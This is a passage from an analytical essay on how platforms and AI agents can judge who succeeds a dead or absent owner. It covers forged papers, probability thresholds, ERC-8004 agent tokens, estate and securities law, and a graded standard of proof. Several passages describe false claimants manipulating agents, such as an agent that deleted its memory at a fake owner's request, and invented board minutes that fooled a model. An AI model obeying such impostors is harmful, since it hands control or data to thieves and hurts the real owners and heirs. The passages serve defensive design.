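Lampson and colleagues want systems to be "fail-secure", meaning a failure may cause the system to deny access it should have granted but never to grant access it should have denied. For succession claims, this means preferring wrongful refusals to wrongful handovers. That default is reasonable for a file server, where a locked-out user can complain to the administrator, but refusing a true heir costs the estate money. How much proof a platform should demand therefore depends on how that loss compares with the harm from a wrongful handover.

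Nobody has measured how often succession claims are false. Suppose that 1,000 people claim agents like the one in the shop, and that one claim in five is false. The platform uses a check that accepts 94% of genuine papers and 37% of forged ones, as GPT-5 did with identity cards. Then 752 of the 800 genuine claimants pass, along with 74 of the 200 false ones, so 91% of the 826 claimants who pass are genuine.

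The same calculation is quicker with odds. Genuine papers pass the check about 2.5 times as often as forged ones (94 divided by 37), a number called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio gives about 10 to 1, which is again 91%. A check with a ratio of 1 would be worthless, since true and false claimants would pass equally often.

Letting people try again removes most of this check's value. If a forger gets five independent tries, the chance that all five fail is 0.63⁵, or about 10%, so about 90% of forgers get through, as does practically every genuine claimant. The platform then accepts 800 genuine claims and 180 false ones, and the chance that an accepted claim is genuine falls back to about 82%, barely above the 80% before the check. Real tries, like repeated attempts at persuasion, would not be fully independent.

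Now suppose the platform asks the court, which confirms 95% of true claimants and 1% of false ones. The true claimants it fails to confirm might include people whose appointment is not yet in the court's system. The false claimants it confirms might include a thief who impersonates the real executor, or who obtained genuine letters with a false death record. The platform accepts 760 true claimants and two false ones, so an accepted claim is 99.7% likely to be genuine. Asking five times would help a thief very little, because the clerk would look at the same record each time.

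Whether 91% or 99.7% is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that a wrongful handover loses the shop's whole $100,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, which is about what Luna's balance lost per week. If *p* is the chance that the claim is genuine, handing over the agent is the cheaper choice only when:

*p* × $2,000 > (1 − *p*) × $100,000

This requires *p* to exceed 98%, or odds better than 50 to 1. The papers fall well short of that, but the court's confirmation is enough.

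A platform could reach 98% with papers alone by making the check stricter. When GPT-5 let through only 1% of forged cards, it rejected 78% of the genuine ones. Here is how the options compare under the same assumptions:

| Policy | False claims accepted, of 200 | Genuine claims refused, of 800 | Chance an accepted claim is genuine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 200 | 0 | 80% | $20.0 million |
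| Papers, five tries | 180 | 0 | 82% | $18.0 million |
| Papers, one try | 74 | 48 | 91% | $7.5 million |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 800 | n/a | $1.6 million |
| Papers, strict check | 2 | 624 | 98.9% | $1.4 million |
| Ask the court | 2 | 40 | 99.7% | $0.3 million |

Checking papers once causes more than four times as much loss as refusing everyone, and the strict check is only slightly better than refusing everyone. Asking the court causes much less loss because it keeps out nearly all the thieves while admitting most of the heirs.

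These results depend heavily on the $2,000 cost of refusing a true heir, which assumes that the heir can return with better proof in about a week. If a refusal cost $20,000, the platform would need to be only 83% sure, and a single check of the papers would be enough. If true heirs were never let in, refusing everyone would do great harm. Anything that reduces the harm from delay, such as a waiting period during which the agent can't spend, lets a platform demand stronger proof.

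The assumption that one claim in five is false matters just as much. The court check has a likelihood ratio of 95, so it can reach odds of 50 to 1 only if the starting odds that a claim is genuine are better than about 0.53 to 1, meaning that fewer than about 65% of claims are false. If two thirds of the 1,000 claims were false, the court would confirm about 317 true claimants and seven false ones. An accepted claim would then be 97.9% likely to be genuine, just below the threshold.

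Such a high share of false claims is plausible. Few small shops have an heir waiting at any given time, but one thief can file claims against hundreds of them, and thieves will prefer a platform known to be easy to fool. The platform may not notice the share rising, because the owners who could complain are absent. It could check the claimant's identity card as well as getting the court's confirmation. With the GPT-5 figures, this would raise 97.9% to about 99.2%, but only if a thief who had fooled the court was no better than other forgers at faking a card.

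### Ranking evidence by what it takes to fake

A platform won't know the likelihood ratio of most evidence, but it can ask what a false claimant would have to do to produce it. This helps because few false claimants will have evidence that is hard to fake.

A single document is the weakest evidence of a claim. A false claimant can write a sale contract in a word processor, and OnlyFake sold fake identity documents for about $15.

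Facts about the owner's life are slightly better evidence, because the claimant must find them out. But an obituary may give her mother's maiden name, a stolen mailbox may supply the rest, and the agent may have revealed the answers in an earlier conversation. Knowledge of the business can even favor a dishonest claimant over an honest one, since a dishonest assistant may know a candle supplier that the owner's brother has never heard of.

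Several papers that agree are harder to fake than one, but how much harder depends on where they came from, so a platform should count independent sources rather than papers. Suppose a claimant presents three papers, and each independently goes through the check that 94% of genuine claimants and 37% of forgers pass. Genuine claimants would pass all three checks 83% of the time and forgers about 5% of the time. Passing all three would raise the odds that the claim is genuine from 4 to 1 to about 66 to 1, which is enough to hand over the agent. But if one forger made all three papers, as Lisa Findley did with the Graceland papers, and anyone who can fool the check once can fool it every time, the odds rise only to about 10 to 1, the same as with one paper.

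Confirmation from the issuer is much stronger evidence than the document itself, because a false claimant must corrupt the issuer's records or intercept the platform's question to the issuer. Its strength depends on what the issuer checked before making the record. The registries in Mark Miller's case recorded whatever he filed, so a company registry's confirmation of a newly listed director is weaker evidence than a court's confirmation of an executor.

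An issuer can also confirm a document in advance by signing it digitally. Das and colleagues note that a passport's chip can be authenticated cryptographically and resists visual forgery, but that reading it takes special equipment and is impractical in many remote checks. If probate courts signed their letters in a similar way, an agent could verify them without phoning anyone. The agent would still need a current source to learn whether the court had since removed the executor.

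The hardest evidence to fake is a signature from a key that the owner registered before the dispute. The private part of the key makes signatures and the public part checks them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private part from the public one, so a forger without the private part can't produce a valid signature, even with a better AI model. He has to steal the key or get his own registered. The registration date matters because a key that arrives with the claim shows only that the claimant has a key.

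### When the key is the owner

With cryptographic keys, an agent doesn't have to judge documents. It only checks whether a signature matches, and neither a sob story nor a 140-message campaign can change the result. But a match shows only that the signer had the key, not who the signer is. The software will therefore accept a thief who has copied the owner's private key and reject an executor who has genuine letters testamentary but no key.

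Ethereum's standard for identifying agents has this weakness. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, *ERC-8004*, 2025) put an agent's entry under the control of the agent's own address and mentioned transferable ownership only as a possible future direction. The later text (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) makes each agent a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique item on the blockchain that people can trade. Whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it.

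The system went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. By May 13 it had more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Most were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The main lessons so far therefore come from the system's design rather than from a record of thefts.

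*ERC-8004 Identity Registry*, a page by the blockchain services company Quicknode, explains what happens when an agent's token is transferred. Each agent has an owner address, which holds the token, and an agent wallet, which the agent uses to sign its work. To appoint a new wallet, the owner needs a signature from that wallet as consent. When the token is transferred, the software erases the old wallet from the record, and the new owner has to appoint another.

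Erasing the wallet is a good precaution in an honest sale because it keeps the new owner from accidentally leaving the seller's wallet able to sign for the agent. It barely slows a thief, who can appoint his own wallet and give the required consent himself. It doesn't help an heir collect the money either, since whoever has the old wallet's key still controls what is in it.

Someone can also own the token without controlling the working agent. According to another proposal published by Ethereum, ordinary NFT standards don't handle the transfer of an agent's model, memory and character. If a thief took the token of the shop's agent but not its hosting account, the real agent would keep running. The thief could still change the public entry to send customers to his own program. According to Quicknode, the agent's ratings follow the token to its new owner, so the thief's program would also take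 over the real agent's good reputation.

That good name gives the thief another way to profit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either serve its customers honestly or cheat them once and start again with a damaged or new identity. A better reputation brings more business, which increases both what the agent can gain by cheating and what it can lose. When starting again is easy, reputation alone may not keep the agent honest. The model is theoretical and isn't about theft, but a thief seems to have more reason to cheat than the agent in the model, because he didn't build the reputation and may lose it as soon as the owner notices.

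Quicknode advises basing trust in an agent on its ratings and on independent checks of its work, not on its identity alone. The ratings are poor evidence for now. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. On the blockchains they studied, they found no working version of the registry for independent checks. Even honest ratings from before a theft are not evidence about the person who controls the agent now.

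The public record of transfers is useful but easy to misread. An account linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses, so a transfer isn't suspicious in itself. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 tokens in a shared contract, which means the recorded owner can be software run by a platform. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* would tie control of an agent to a second token. Selling that token would give the buyer control without changing the ERC-8004 ownership record, so a platform that checked only that record would miss the sale.

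For an heir, the most serious gap is that ERC-8004 has no procedure for an owner's death or for a lost or stolen key. Suppose the shop owner registered her agent this way and kept the key on a phone in her desk. Her brother gets letters from the probate court but can't unlock the phone, while her assistant knows the code. The assistant can sign a valid transfer and the brother can't, so in this case relying on the signature would identify the wrong person as her successor.

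Other designs prevent some abuses but leave other problems. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, blocks all transfers of an agent's identity. This would stop the assistant from transferring the agent to himself, but he could still use the owner's key, and an honest heir or buyer couldn't take over the identity either. Under ERC-8226, which its developers promoted in the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a verified principal would give an agent authority with a time limit and a spending cap. This would limit the damage a stolen agent could do, and its authority would expire some time after the owner died. But somebody has to verify the principal, and the brother would have to convince that person that he had taken his sister's place.

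An owner can avoid much of this by registering her brother's own key while she is well, with a rule that it takes effect only if she dies or loses capacity. He would never need her phone, and a forger couldn't copy his signature, though someone else would still have to confirm her death.

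## What a platform or an agent can reasonably demand

A key registered in advance helps only the owners who planned ahead. Most people haven't decided what should happen to their accounts after they die, according to Flanagan and colleagues, so a platform also needs rules for owners who left no instructions. American law already deals with two similar problems, access to a dead person's online accounts and the transfer of a dead shareholder's shares.

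### The papers an online service may ask for

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (RUFADAA, 2015) is a model law for US states. It gives rights to personal representatives, court-appointed managers of a living person's property, holders of a power of attorney, and trustees. A relative who is none of these has no rights under the act, and the act has no procedure for someone who bought a business.

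To get a dead user's records, a personal representative sends the service a written request, a copy of the death certificate, and a copy of her letters of appointment, small-estate affidavit or court order. The service can also ask for an account number or username, evidence linking the account to the user, or a court's finding that it was his. Someone with a power of attorney sends that document and certifies, under penalty of perjury, that it is still in effect.

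This list covers most of a succession claim, but it doesn't include proof that the sender is the person named in the papers. A thief who had copied a real executor's letters could send everything on the list.

The act also treats records differently depending on how private they are. By default, a representative gets a catalogue of the dead person's messages, which lists who wrote to whom and when. The representative gets the messages themselves only if the dead person had consented or a court orders it. An agent's memory files are hard to classify under this rule, because one file may contain the week's sales alongside a customer's complaint copied from an email.

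RUFADAA mainly governs who can view digital assets. The commission explains in its comments that access to a digital asset doesn't mean the fiduciary owns it or may make transactions with it. A representative can read a dead man's online bank statements under the act, but she needs authority from other law to move the money. The service can choose to give her full access to the account, partial access, or only a copy of its contents, and it doesn't have to let her take over the user's contract.

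An executor also may not use her authority to impersonate the user. If the shop owner's brother were her executor and wrote to the agent from her mailbox as though he were her, he would be going beyond what the act allows, even though the agent, which takes its orders by email, would obey him.

Two of the act's rules would work badly for agents. The first gives a service 60 days to comply once it has the papers (the number is in brackets, so a state can choose another). If the shop lost money as fast as Luna's did, about $2,000 a week, the estate could lose around $17,000 in that time. The second lets a service refuse a request if it learns that somebody has lawfully used the account since the request arrived. Such use is a sensible sign that a mailbox's owner is alive, but the shop's agent logs in all day with credentials the owner gave it. A platform that counted those logins could keep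 treating the dead owner as alive for as long as the agent ran.

The act protects a service from liability for what it does in good faith to comply. Since the act doesn't require anyone to hand over command of a working agent, a platform that gave a thief that command might not be protected, and could end up in the same position as the registrar that gave away sex.com.

### How a company transfers a dead shareholder's shares

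Shares are a closer match for an agent than old emails are, because whoever controls them can sell them the same day. The relevant rules are in Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which states adopt with small variations. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-402*, a company that is asked to register a transfer may require:

- a guarantee of the signature of the person giving the instruction, with reasonable assurance of his identity
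- evidence that a fiduciary, such as an executor, really holds that office
- if there are several fiduciaries, reasonable assurance that everyone who has to sign has signed.

It may also ask for further reasonable assurance. When a court appointed the fiduciary, the evidence in Massachusetts is a certificate from the court dated no more than 60 days before he presents it. The New York State Senate's *Section 8-402* has the same list but accepts a certificate up to six months old. The date matters because courts can remove executors. If a court removed one the day after issuing his certificate, he could still use it for almost two months in Massachusetts and almost six in New York. A platform can close this gap by phoning the clerk on the day of the handover.

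The signature guarantee has no counterpart in RUFADAA. The guarantor is usually a bank, and the company must have reason to think the guarantor can pay. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-306*, the guarantor promises that the signature was genuine, that the signer was the right person to give the instruction (or had authority from that person), and that the signer had the legal capacity to sign. If any of this is false, the guarantor must cover the losses of anyone who relied on the guarantee. It can then claim the money back from the person whose signature it guaranteed.

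Suppose a thief poses as an executor, fools a bank into guaranteeing his signature, and has $100,000 of shares moved into his name. The company can recover its loss from the bank. The bank can pursue the thief, but he has probably disappeared, so in practice the bank bears the loss. This gives it a strong reason to check him carefully before guaranteeing his signature. The bank's liability also grows with the loss, so bribing it would cost a thief far more than reimbursing witnesses who stand to lose only a fixed deposit.

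The guarantee would also help with sales, where forged papers are otherwise hard to check. A bank guarantees the seller's signature when she signs, while it can still identify her. If she disappears six months later, the buyer has the bank's guarantee that the signature is hers, as well as a contract that anyone could have typed.

An ordinary guarantor does not promise that the transfer is rightful, so a bank acting as guarantor is not liable under its guarantee if an executor steals from the beneficiaries. Article 8 is about securities, so a platform that wanted the same protection for agents would have to find a bank or insurer willing to promise it by contract. A guarantor who knows nothing about AI agents may charge a lot or refuse.

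Article 8 also has a useful rule for disputes. If someone has told a company in advance not to register a transfer and a request for one then arrives, the company can notify both sides and hold the transfer. According to the New York State Senate, the hold can last at most 30 days, during which the objector has to get a court's help or a bond that would cover the losses. That is about right for the insolvent company whose former chief executive still has the password. He would hear about the liquidator's claim and could take his objection to a judge, but the objection alone would only delay her.

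### Successors named in advance

Some services let users choose a successor while they are alive. Flanagan and colleagues cite Facebook's Legacy Contact and Google's Inactive Account Manager, and call technology companies' tools inconsistent and inadequate. Under RUFADAA, such a setting is an "online tool" and overrides a will if the user can change it at any time. If the user left no direction at all, the service's terms apply.

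An agent platform could easily offer a similar setting, and it would spare many families a dispute. But if an owner named her husband in 2024, divorced him in 2025, and then wrote a new will in favor of her brother but forgot to change the setting, the priority rule would still give her ex-husband the better claim to her digital records. The person named in an online tool is also not held to a fiduciary's legal standard of conduct. A platform should ask owners to reconfirm their choice every year, and should let the named person see and preserve things more readily than it lets them spend money.

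Employers have a simpler solution because they already know who is in charge of whom. Microsoft's Entra service manages logins for organizations, and its Agent ID product gives each AI agent its own identity. Microsoft says every agent must have at least one human *sponsor*, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the organization still needs it. An agent may also have an *owner*, here meaning a technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials.

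If a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. Another Microsoft page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow, so it isn't entirely clear how much happens without setup. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows the transfer happens silently. The agent keeps all its permissions, and the new sponsor may not know about the agent.

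This process takes the successor from a record the employer made before the sponsor left, so nobody presents a document that could be forged. A thief would have to get into the staff directory and list himself as the sponsor's manager, which is harder than forging a letter. The weakness is that a manager may inherit agents without being told, and then neglect them as if their principal were still absent.

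Microsoft is also testing a policy for unused agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to the company's documentation, describes a preview that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would not affect the shop's agent, which is busy every day even though its owner is inactive. A second preview feature, periodic reconfirmation, fits her case better because the agent can continue only if somebody responds from time to time.

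### What strict demands cost honest people

A platform or agent that demands the longest list of requirements from each of these laws may shut out honest claimants, most of whom have never made such a claim before and many of whom are grieving. Flanagan and colleagues write that families suffer when services lock them out of accounts, and that valuable assets can vanish.

John Ajemian died in 2006 without a will, and a court appointed his brother and sister to administer his estate. Yahoo refused to give them the contents of his email account, though nobody accused them of forging anything. In 2013 a Massachusetts appeals court ruled in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!*, which the Uniform Law Commission cites in its comments, that they could bring their case in that state. In 2017 the state's highest court held that federal privacy law didn't forbid Yahoo to disclose the emails, but it sent the case back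 because Yahoo argued that its terms of service allowed it to refuse. Yahoo had reason to be cautious, since Ajemian had never said whether he wanted his family to read his mail, but an estate with a running business could not have waited eleven years.

The expense of proof falls hardest on small estates and people who buy small shops, because proof costs about the same whatever the asset is worth. If a lawyer, a court filing and a signature guarantee cost $3,000 together, that is 3% of the value of a $100,000 shop and 60% of a $5,000 one. The buyer of a $5,000 shop would sensibly give up the claim. Platforms can reduce this cost by asking for less proof when less is at stake, and by offering a transfer button that buyer and seller both press before the buyer pays, so that the buyer never has to prove a sale by an absent seller.

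Lenient rules also hurt people. Flanagan and colleagues warn of coerced access to accounts, and they list elder abuse, abuse by a partner, overreach by institutions and "inheritance without intent" among the ways people can abuse delegated authority. Coercion is particularly hard for a platform to detect because the documents are genuine. If a husband bullies his wife into signing a power of attorney, the signature is hers, the notary did meet her, and a bank could honestly guarantee the signature. The best protection is probably a notice to somebody she chose when he wasn't in the room, with enough time for that person to act.

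Inheritance without intent is the mistake of assuming that the owner would have wanted their nearest relative to inherit the agent. An estranged daughter, for example, may be entitled to the money from her mother's shop, but the shop's agent may also remember four years of what her mother wrote about her. A platform can give her the business records she needs and withhold private material unless her mother agreed to share it. *WAKE* (2026), which proposes a will stored inside the agent, includes rules that remove chosen categories of memory before anyone inherits them. It also lets the owner order the agent's complete deletion, with no appeal. That is reasonable for a diary but not for a shop's accounts, because the owner's creditors are entitled to be paid before anyone's wishes are carried out.

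### A graded standard

A platform can give a claimant less than full control of the agent. If he turns out to be lying, pausing the agent for a week does much less harm than giving him its balance, so a pause should require much less proof.

The rule for each step is the one that produced the 98% threshold for a full handover. A step is worth taking when the chance that the claim is genuine, *p*, satisfies:

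*p* > harm if the claim is false ÷ (harm if it is false + cost of refusing if it is true)

Suppose that pausing the agent's optional purchases saves the estate $1,500 a week if the owner is dead, but costs the owner $500 a week in missed sales if the owner is alive. A pause is then worthwhile if the claim is more than 25% likely to be genuine. Now suppose that showing the shop's records to a fraud does $10,000 of harm, mostly to customers, while withholding them from a real executor for another week costs the estate $500. The platform should then be about 95% sure the claim is genuine before it shares the records.

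These figures are invented, but the gaps between them are large enough that they would remain even if the figures were off by a lot. Even if two thirds of all claims were false, papers that passed the GPT-5 check once would have about a 56% chance of coming from a genuine claimant. That is easily enough to justify a pause, but far too low to justify anything else. A court's confirmation would raise the probability to 97.9%, which is enough to open the records but not quite enough to release the money.

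A waiting period could make up the difference, but thirty days at $500 a week would cost each honest heir about $2,100. In the case where one claim in five was false, the court confirmed 760 genuine claimants and two thieves. Making all of them wait would cost the honest ones about $1.6 million and prevent at most $200,000 of theft. Requiring every claimant to wait is therefore a bad policy unless false claims are very common.

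It makes more sense to delay only what an honest heir can easily wait for. A shop may need to buy candles this week, but an estate rarely needs the shop's spare cash that soon. If the agent could resume ordinary trade and the platform held back only withdrawals and new instructions, the wait might cost each heir $100, or $76,000 in all, and would pay for itself if it stopped two in five thefts.

| What the claimant can have | What he must show |
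|---|---|
| A pause on optional purchases and unusual payments | His name, a way to reach him, and a death certificate or similar paper that passes a basic check |
| A copy of the business records | The court's own confirmation of his appointment, proof of identity, and evidence that the account belonged to the dead owner |
| Ordinary trade again, under the owner's old instructions and limits | The same, and his written approval |
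| New instructions, new payees, new passwords, or money paid out | The same, with notice to the owner and her stored contacts, and 30 days without an objection that a court upholds |

In place of a court's confirmation, a platform can ask a buyer for the seller's confirmation from her own account, or for a contract that names the agent and carries a guaranteed signature. For a company's new officer, it can rely on the public register if his entry is old enough to be credible, or on confirmation from directors appointed before him. Where the agent controls only a few hundred dollars, a platform could reasonably accept a small-estate affidavit and a short wait. The requirements in the last row should stay strict for any agent with a wallet worth stealing.

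### The stranger and the shop

Under this standard, the agent responds to the stranger with the death certificate by pausing some of its work. It still ships orders that customers have paid for, answers their questions and pays the hosting bill, but it stops buying new stock and sends no money to suppliers it has not paid before.

The platform writes to the owner that day at every address and number it had before the claim arrived, and to any emergency contact she gave. RUFADAA allows such a notice but doesn't require it. The message should ask her to log in as usual and should contain no link, because the LastPass attackers used one. One address isn't enough, since an owner might have only a 50% chance of seeing a message there within 30 days. Writing to three people who each had an independent 50% chance would raise the chance that somebody notices to 87.5%.

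Suppose the stranger really is her brother. A week later he sends letters from the probate court. The platform looks up the court's number itself and calls the clerk, who confirms his appointment. He shows his passport on a video call, and the platform sends him the sales ledger, the supplier list and the account balance, but no passwords. He lets the agent resume trading. After 30 days with no objection, the platform issues him new credentials and cancels the old ones, so that the assistant who knew the code to the owner's phone can't use them. It pays the surplus only into a bank account in the name of the estate. A bank will usually want to see the letters before it opens such an account, so this adds another check at no cost to the platform.

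If the stranger is a thief, he will get the pause, but the court clerk must then confirm his letters. The clerk will do so if he used a false death record to get genuine letters, which leaves only the notices and the 30-day wait to protect the owner. These will probably work if she is on a long holiday with her phone. If she is in a coma and gave no other contact, they will fail, and this standard offers no good way to protect her.

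### When a false notice shuts down a living owner's agent

If a claim can easily pause an agent, people who have no interest in taking it over could use false claims to harm the business it runs. A rival shop could send a fake death certificate in the first week of December, and an angry former partner could send one every month. The $500 a week in the example is an average, and a candle shop that can't restock before Christmas might lose ten times that.

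This objection is sound, and it limits how easy a pause can be to obtain. If pranksters began requesting pauses often and 19 in 20 claims were false, a document that passed the basic check would be only about 12% likely to come from a genuine claimant, below the 25% that justifies a pause. The platform would then have to confirm the death with the registry before pausing the agent. It should count mistaken pauses and tighten the rule when the count rises.

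The pause can also be made easy to undo. Microsoft's rules offer one model, in which a sponsor can switch an agent off but only an owner or administrator can switch it on again (*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, 2026). A claimant should likewise be able to ask for a pause but not to end one or gain anything from it. The owner should be able to end the pause in a minute by logging in with her usual second proof of identity. If nobody supports the claim with better evidence, the pause should lapse after two weeks. A second claim about the same owner should need the registry's confirmation from the start, because otherwise 26 forged certificates, submitted one after another, would be enough to keep a shop paused for a year.

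A login shouldn't always be enough to end the pause. If the owner is dead and her assistant has her password and phone, the assistant can log in as her and announce that she is well. The platform can accept a login as grounds to resume buying candles, but before rejecting a claim that a court has confirmed, it should ask the owner to appear in person or on a call. A living owner can do this, and it would be difficult for the assistant to fake.

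Some owners may prefer risking theft to having their agent paused. An owner whose agent trades in a fast market, where an hour's pause is expensive, could choose that only a court order will stop it. The platform should allow this, as long as it asks for her choice while she is alive and well.

### What the agent itself can do

Most of this work belongs to the platform, which has staff, a telephone and the power to change who controls the account. But the agent will often hear of a claim first, because its address is on the shop's website. It can do four useful things.

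An agent can try to reach the owner through channels it already had, ignoring any that the claimant supplied. *WAKE* describes an agent that tries the owner directly, then secondary channels, then emergency contacts, and finally relies on a verifier the owner chose to confirm the death. The verifier is the most valuable part because a human friend can drive to the owner's house. But if the only verifier is also the person who inherits, their confirmation gives the agent no independent evidence.

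If the owner registered her brother's key last year, the agent can ask a claimant who says he is the brother to sign a new message, then check the signature against that key. If the check fails, the agent should refer him to the platform without accusing him of fraud, since the real brother may have lost his key.

The agent can refer the claim to the platform, forwarding everything it received. It should tell the claimant where to send his papers and decline to debate them. It should not confirm the owner's address, the balance or the name of her bank, because a false claimant can use each answer to make his next paper more convincing. An honest heir loses very little by this if somebody at the platform reads the referral, but if nobody does, the referral only delays a refusal.

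An agent can avoid doing anything irreversible while a claim over it is unresolved. Ash deleted its own memory at the request of a false owner, and the files could not have been restored later because nobody had copied them. An agent facing such a claim should not erase its notes, close accounts, change the address it takes orders from, or make a large payment to somebody new. *WAKE* calls this caretaker mode, with critical tasks still running and discretionary ones on hold. The agent shouldn't stop all trade because of one email, however, since a rival shop could then halt its business without even producing a certificate.

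Developers can build some of this into a model's instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction from OpenAI, developers or users a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the one with more authority. It is also supposed to control its real-world effects carefully when it has to fill in details for itself.

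A platform can use this ranking by putting its succession procedure in the developer's instructions. A user who then writes that the board has suspended the procedure has no authority to change it. That would have been a better defense against the Wall Street Journal's invented minutes than asking the model to judge them. But the ranking covers roles and can't establish who holds them, so it wouldn't stop someone who writes from the owner's mailbox. The safest design gives the agent no power to change whom it obeys, so a claimant gains nothing by persuading it.

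### Agents with no platform

If an owner who ran OpenClaw on a computer in the back of her shop dies, her executor has no platform to ask for access. Under RUFADAA, a fiduciary with authority over a dead person's property, such as an executor, has the right to access any digital asset that no service holds, and any stored on the person's laptop or phone. State computer-crime laws then treat the fiduciary as an authorized user, but the Uniform Law Commission cautions that federal courts may not.

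A legal right doesn't unlock an encrypted disk, though. If the owner told nobody her passphrase, her executor can switch off the computer at the wall and perhaps do little else. If the assistant knows the passphrase, he can take over the agent without making a claim to anyone, so no one will call a clerk or wait 30 days.

Such agents still depend on other companies. A bank issued the card, a model provider answers the agent's requests, and a registrar controls the shop's web address. Each can apply its own version of the graded standard to the part it controls. The bank's version matters most because banks already have procedures for dead customers. An executor who can't get into the agent can still stop it from spending the estate's money through the bank. He would have to find all these companies first, so it helps if the owner keeps a list of them with her will.

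An agent that holds cryptocurrency under its own key and pays for rented computers with it has hardly any company behind it that could demand proof from a claimant, so its owner has to arrange everything beforehand. She might, for example, require two of three keys for any large payment and give one each to her brother and her lawyer. Without an arrangement like this, an honest successor has nobody to prove their claim to.

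### A company for every agent

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a legal structure, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that would give every agent something like a platform. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, as an ordinary corporation can. AI agents would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, without which the law would treat the A-corp as not having acted. The human owner would first give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

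Arbel and colleagues' proposal is about liability. They want a court to be able to find the human behind an agent that has done harm, and to penalize the right group of agents when no human could have prevented it. But the proposal would also give every agent the advantages of being owned by a company. A buyer of the shares would not have to argue that the sale included the agent, and an heir could prove his position under rules like section 8-402, which lawyers and banks already know how to use. The platform could check his claim against an official list of owners.

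That list would be reliable only if the A-corp registry checked what people filed. Otherwise the registry would be as easy to fool as the ones Mark Miller used. A thief could also copy the certificate, or its owner could lose it, as with any other key. The registry would need a way to cancel it and issue a new one, and anyone asking for a replacement would have to bring much the same evidence as the brother did.

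An A-corp could also make an owner's absence harder to notice. Its AI manager would already hold the certificate and could keep trading for years after the only shareholder had died, with her name still on the register as the responsible human. Requiring owners to reconfirm their role regularly would help here too. If no living owner had done so for a year, the registry could suspend the certificate's larger powers while still allowing ordinary trade.

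Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough and consider legal mandates, so A-corps are unlikely to help anyone soon. An ordinary company can already do part of what an A-corp would do. Delaware, for instance, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings. If the shop owner put her business into a company and made her brother a second director, he could speak for the company the day after she died. The platform could find him in a record that was years old, and a stranger with a death certificate couldn't take his place by writing a letter. But she would have to trust him with that power while she was alive.
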